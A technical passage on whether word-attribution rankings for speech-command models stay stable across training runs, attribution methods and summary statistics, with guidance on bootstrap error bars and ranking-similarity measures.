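Shen and colleagues assume that runs with the same starting model and similarly high accuracy rely on similar cues, so they attribute disagreement between the rankings to the method. The runs did perform alike on the test set, with accuracy of 99.7% for action and 99.9% for object and location. Their predictions also agreed almost perfectly (a Fleiss' kappa of at least 0.997, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement).

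But most of those recordings are easy, and two models can get an easy command right for different reasons. On the recordings that at least one run got wrong, kappa was only 0.52 for action, 0.59 for location and 0.60 for object. The runs therefore shared many of their mistakes, but far from all of them. These figures are weak evidence either way. At 99.7% accuracy, each run mislabels the action in about 11 of the 3,793 test recordings, so the kappa for action is based on at most about 100 recordings. Leaving out the recordings that all nine runs got right also lowers kappa.

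Speech recognition provides stronger evidence against the assumption. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech language model six times on the same 460 hours of audiobooks, starting from identical weights. On new audiobook recordings, the six word error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other. On Common Voice, they were up to 8.57 points apart, and the run with the lowest error rate on audiobooks had the highest on Common Voice. Three runs of a larger version of the model differed by up to 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 on Common Voice. Transcription is a different task, but the result shows that runs can differ greatly even when their test scores are nearly identical.

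Differences in rankings between runs can reflect real differences between the models. Suppose "newspaper" has the top score for the label "bring" in three runs and "get" has it in the other six. An unreliable attribution method could cause this, but so could a shortcut that only three of the models learned. Adding "newspaper" to other commands would help to distinguish these explanations. If this often changes the prediction to "bring" in the three runs but rarely does in the other six, the scores differ because of what the models learned.

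It is easier to test whether the rankings stay the same with leave-one-out, because the method is not random. If the recordings and word boundaries are the same, any difference between runs must come from the models, although it may reflect how they react to the silent gap where a word was removed. LIME samples randomly, so it also needs to be repeated on a single model.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, separated these two sources for SHAP, a popular method that estimates Shapley values by sampling. They varied the training seed with the explanation settings fixed, then varied the sampling with the model fixed. They used tabular data, such as records of loan applicants. Retraining usually caused more disagreement on the two smaller datasets, while sampling caused more on the two larger ones. In the worst case they describe in detail, two explanations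 of the same model's prediction for the same input had different top features 42.9% of the time.

### Agreement on recordings and agreement on rankings

Shen and colleagues compared scores within recordings but did not average them into a ranking of words, so their results don't show whether "pause" would still be linked to "decrease" after retraining. Their models also seem to be considerably more accurate than the one used for the published ranking.

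A ranking could be more stable than the scores it combines, because averaging reduces random differences. Work on medical signals and images gives some support for this. In *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that read electrocardiograms, attributions from different training seeds had an average correlation of only 0.52. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) reports that attribution maps for images also vary across seeds, but its summaries over a whole dataset were stable.

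Two runs can also agree closely on average across recordings but disagree about a particular word. If 40 of the 3,793 test recordings contain "pause", two runs could disagree completely on all of them and lower the average agreement by only about 0.01. Small changes in the averages can also reorder words whose scores are close. Hwang and colleagues found that the distance between two sets of scores practically never exceeded their threshold for disagreement, yet on one dataset the difference between the sets' top three features exceeded its own threshold in up to 49% of comparisons. The rankings from different runs therefore have to be compared directly.

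### Different methods favour different words

Changing the attribution method can alter a ranking even if the model stays the same. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2024) applied six methods to one text model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, and compared the four highest-scoring tokens in each example. For integrated gradients and two related methods, about 10% of these tokens were punctuation marks. Nearly every sentence ends with a full stop whatever the label, so the model is unlikely to use full stops as a shortcut, and the high scores for punctuation probably come from the methods.

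They also examined 1,963 phrases made up of a noun and a determiner, such as "the" or "this". The plain gradient method selected the noun in 99% of them. In almost half of those cases, a variant that multiplies the gradient by the input selected the determiner. Averaging would not remove such a systematic difference.

The methods agreed more when Kamp and colleagues compared whole phrases instead of tokens. On a scale from 0.5 (no overlap) to 1, average agreement was 0.61 for tokens and 0.69 for phrases, compared with 0.54 and 0.57 for random choices. The researchers suggest that some methods find the approximate location of the important information but not the exact word. That may be enough to explain a sentence, but ranking words requires identifying the exact word.

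This may also affect the study by Porjazovski and colleagues, in which integrated gradients often ranked "a" or "the" first. In the text experiment, about 40% of the tokens that integrated gradients selected were stop words. Some of the speech models' apparent reliance on articles could therefore come from the attribution method.

Integrated gradients was the most reliable method for detailed scores in Shen and colleagues' tests, but in the text experiment it often agreed with other methods no better than with a shuffled version of itself. A method can therefore give consistent results that disagree with those of other methods. Agreement between methods doesn't prove that they are faithful either, because leave-one-out and LIME both silence words and could be wrong in the same way.

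*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that decision-tree models and linear models can classify people identically but have different important features. So if a pipeline and an end-to-end model rank words differently, that alone does not show that either ranking is wrong.

### One set of scores, four rankings

Even with one model and one attribution method, the ranking depends on how one summarises the scores. The usual default outside speech is the mean absolute score. All ten machine-learning developers whom Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, first interviewed used rankings based on it. The researchers compared it with three alternatives:

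- The range is the highest score minus the lowest.
- The typical range is the 95th percentile minus the 5th, which leaves out extreme cases.
- The frequency in the top three is the share of examples in which a feature has one of the three largest absolute scores.

In a model that predicts whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year, investment losses ranked eighth by mean absolute score but second by range, because a few people had extreme values. Investment gains ranked third by mean absolute score (0.73) but were among the top three features for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours had a much lower mean absolute score (0.43) but were in the top three for 34%.

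For spoken words, the two ranges together would help distinguish a shortcut that works in some sentences from a single odd recording. The table uses two invented examples from earlier sections. "Switch" scores 0 for "activate" in 90 recordings and 0.9 in 10, while "pause" scores −0.19 for "decrease" in 39 recordings and 0.60 in one.

| Word and label | Mean absolute score | Range | Typical range |
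|---|---|---|---|
| "switch", activate | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| "pause", decrease | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0 |

"Switch" is a better candidate for a shortcut than "pause", even though "pause" has a higher mean absolute score. Both words have a large range, but only "switch" has a large typical range.

Okeson and colleagues showed all four rankings to seven of the developers. Five used disagreements between the rankings as a starting point for finding new insights or faults. One followed up a feature that ranked highly by frequency and found patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, which was almost certainly a data error. As the researchers had hoped, the extra rankings also made the developers less sure of their first impressions, but several worried about the time needed to compare the rankings.

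### What the impossibility theorems prove

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some attribution scores can be useless for predicting how a model behaves when an input changes. The theorems cover methods with two properties:

- A method is *complete* if the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output for some baseline, such as silence.
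- It is *linear* if, for a model that only adds up separate effects of each feature, a feature's score depends on its own effect alone.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Completeness ties the score to the baseline, which may be far from the input of interest, although people often see both properties as advantages. Suppose a model has one input, currently at 0.8, and its output is 0.9 there and 0.5 at the baseline of 0. A complete method must give the input a score of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, whether the output is flat around 0.8 or rises steeply there. If the output at 0 were 0.9 instead, the score would be 0, even if the model behaved the same near 0.8.

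Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this is possible for any input and any score if the type of model is flexible enough, as ordinary neural networks are. For any two kinds of behaviour near the input, one model can show the first and another the second while both have the same score. Someone who has only the score therefore cannot be sure of doing better than guessing how the model behaves there.

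Real models may not resemble these worst cases. The researchers tested this by training ten networks on each of eight datasets and using the scores to predict how the output would respond to small changes in a feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. The plain gradient and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

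The theorems do not cover the two methods that Pastor and colleagues used. Neither leave-one-out nor LIME is complete. For example, the leave-one-out action scores for "Turn up the bedroom heat" added up to 1.215. The proof also concerns features that can change gradually, whereas a word in these methods is either audible or silent. Still, Shapley values for words can mislead in a similar way. In the example with "louder" and "up", each word has a Shapley value of 0.44, but silencing either one alone changes nothing.

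The researchers advise stating the question precisely and then running the model many times to answer it. In one of their examples, reliably checking whether a model responds to small changes in ten pixels takes about 20,000 runs. The test with "newspaper" would take far fewer.

### An error bar for a word's average

The usual 95% interval for an average is about two standard errors either side, where the standard error is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of their number. Like the z-test, this assumes independent recordings, but recordings that share a sentence or a speaker tend to have similar scores. A simple model of a word's score is:

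score = overall average + speaker effect + sentence effect + remainder

For data of this kind, Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, gives the variance of the average over N recordings:

variance = (ν₁σ₁² + ν₂σ₂² + σ₃²) / N

σ₁, σ₂ and σ₃ are the standard deviations of the speaker effect, the sentence effect and the remainder. For a typical recording, ν₁ is the number of recordings by the same speaker, including that one, and ν₂ is the number of recordings of the same sentence. The variance is the square of the standard error.

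Suppose ten speakers each read every sentence once, and a word has an average score of 0.60, with standard deviations of 0.10 for speakers, 0.20 for sentences and 0.10 for the remaining variation.

| | One sentence | Eight sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings (N) | 10 | 80 |
| ν₁ (same speaker) | 1 | 8 |
| ν₂ (same sentence) | 10 | 10 |
| Naive 95% interval | 0.51 to 0.69 | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| Interval for new speakers and sentences | 0.20 to 1.00 | 0.45 to 0.75 |

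With one sentence, the proper interval is more than four times as wide as the naive one. All ten recordings share the same sentence effect, so their scores look consistent even if the word would score very differently in another sentence. The naive interval is reasonable only for predicting scores for new speakers' recordings of that same sentence.

Resampling, also called bootstrapping, can estimate the wider interval without the formula. Owen's version draws speakers and sentences separately, at random and with replacement, and keeps the recordings of the drawn sentences by the drawn speakers. If a speaker is drawn twice and a sentence three times, every recording of that sentence by that speaker counts six times. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) describes this counting rule for a similar case, in which participants respond to words. Repeating the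 draw 1,000 times gives 1,000 averages, and the middle 95% of them form the interval. The model doesn't need to be run again because the scores already exist.

Resampling individual recordings instead would reproduce the naive interval. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) shows that this mistake can also severely underestimate the variance when there are more than two factors, such as speakers, sentences and training runs. A related mistake is common in tests of language models. *evalci* (2026) notes, citing earlier work, that standard errors can more than triple when they account for repeated answers to the same question.

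No resampling method is exact for data like these. Owen's method tends to make the interval slightly too wide when there are many speakers and sentences, and too narrow when there are very few sentences. Resampling two sentences captures, on average, only half of the variance between sentences, and resampling one captures none because every draw returns the same sentence. For a word that occurs in only one sentence, one has to either estimate the sentence effect from words that occur in several or state that the average applies only to that sentence.

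The choice of speakers can also affect the rankings. When Ginjala and colleagues resampled speakers instead of recordings on Common Voice, their intervals hardly changed, because the 8,998 recordings came from 6,048 people. The Fluent Speech Commands test set has only ten speakers, so one unusual voice can affect hundreds of scores.

These intervals do not account for how much results change when the model is retrained. Another of Ginjala and colleagues' test sets shows the difference for the group of speakers with the highest error rate. That rate varied by 4.68 percentage points across the six runs, while the interval from resampling one run's recordings was 1.76 points wide.

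### Reporting how stable a ranking is

The simplest measure of a ranking's stability is the share of repetitions in which a word makes the top 15. Resampling gives this share if one recomputes the whole ranking after each draw. Resampling also helps identify words that occur in too few sentences. If the test set has all 248 sentences, a draw of 248 with replacement misses any particular sentence 37% of the time, so a word that occurs in only one sentence can make the top 15 in at most about 63% of draws.

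Hwang and colleagues compare two complete lists using the Jaccard measure, which divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across both lists. Two top-15 lists with 12 words in common contain 18 distinct words, so their similarity is 12/18, or 0.67. Two lists of 15 words chosen at random from a vocabulary of 124 would share about two words.

The Jaccard measure ignores order, so Hwang and colleagues also use rank-biased overlap. This measure compares the top word in each list, then the top two, then the top three and so on, giving more weight to the top of the list. Swapping the first and second words leaves the lists with nothing in common at the first step, while swapping the 14th and 15th doesn't affect the first 13 steps.

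Results for retraining, scoring methods and resampling should be kept apart, because each kind of instability calls for a different response. The following invented results are for nine runs, with resampling applied to one run in which all four words made the top 15:

| Word and label | Top 15 in resamples | Top 15 in runs, leave-one-out | Top 15 in runs, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| "off", deactivate | 100% | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
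| "newspaper", bring | 98% | 3 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| "sock", bring | 60% | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| "the", increase | 99% | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

The rank of "off" is stable in every respect. The rank of "newspaper" depends on the training run, so the next step is to test the word in other commands. "Sock" probably occurs in too few sentences and needs new recordings. The rank of "the" depends on the scoring method, which is a reason to check the word's boundaries and try a different mask.

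Nine runs are enough to show that a link appears in some runs but not others, but too few to estimate precisely how often it appears. If a word ranks in the top 15 in three of nine runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about 7% to 70%.
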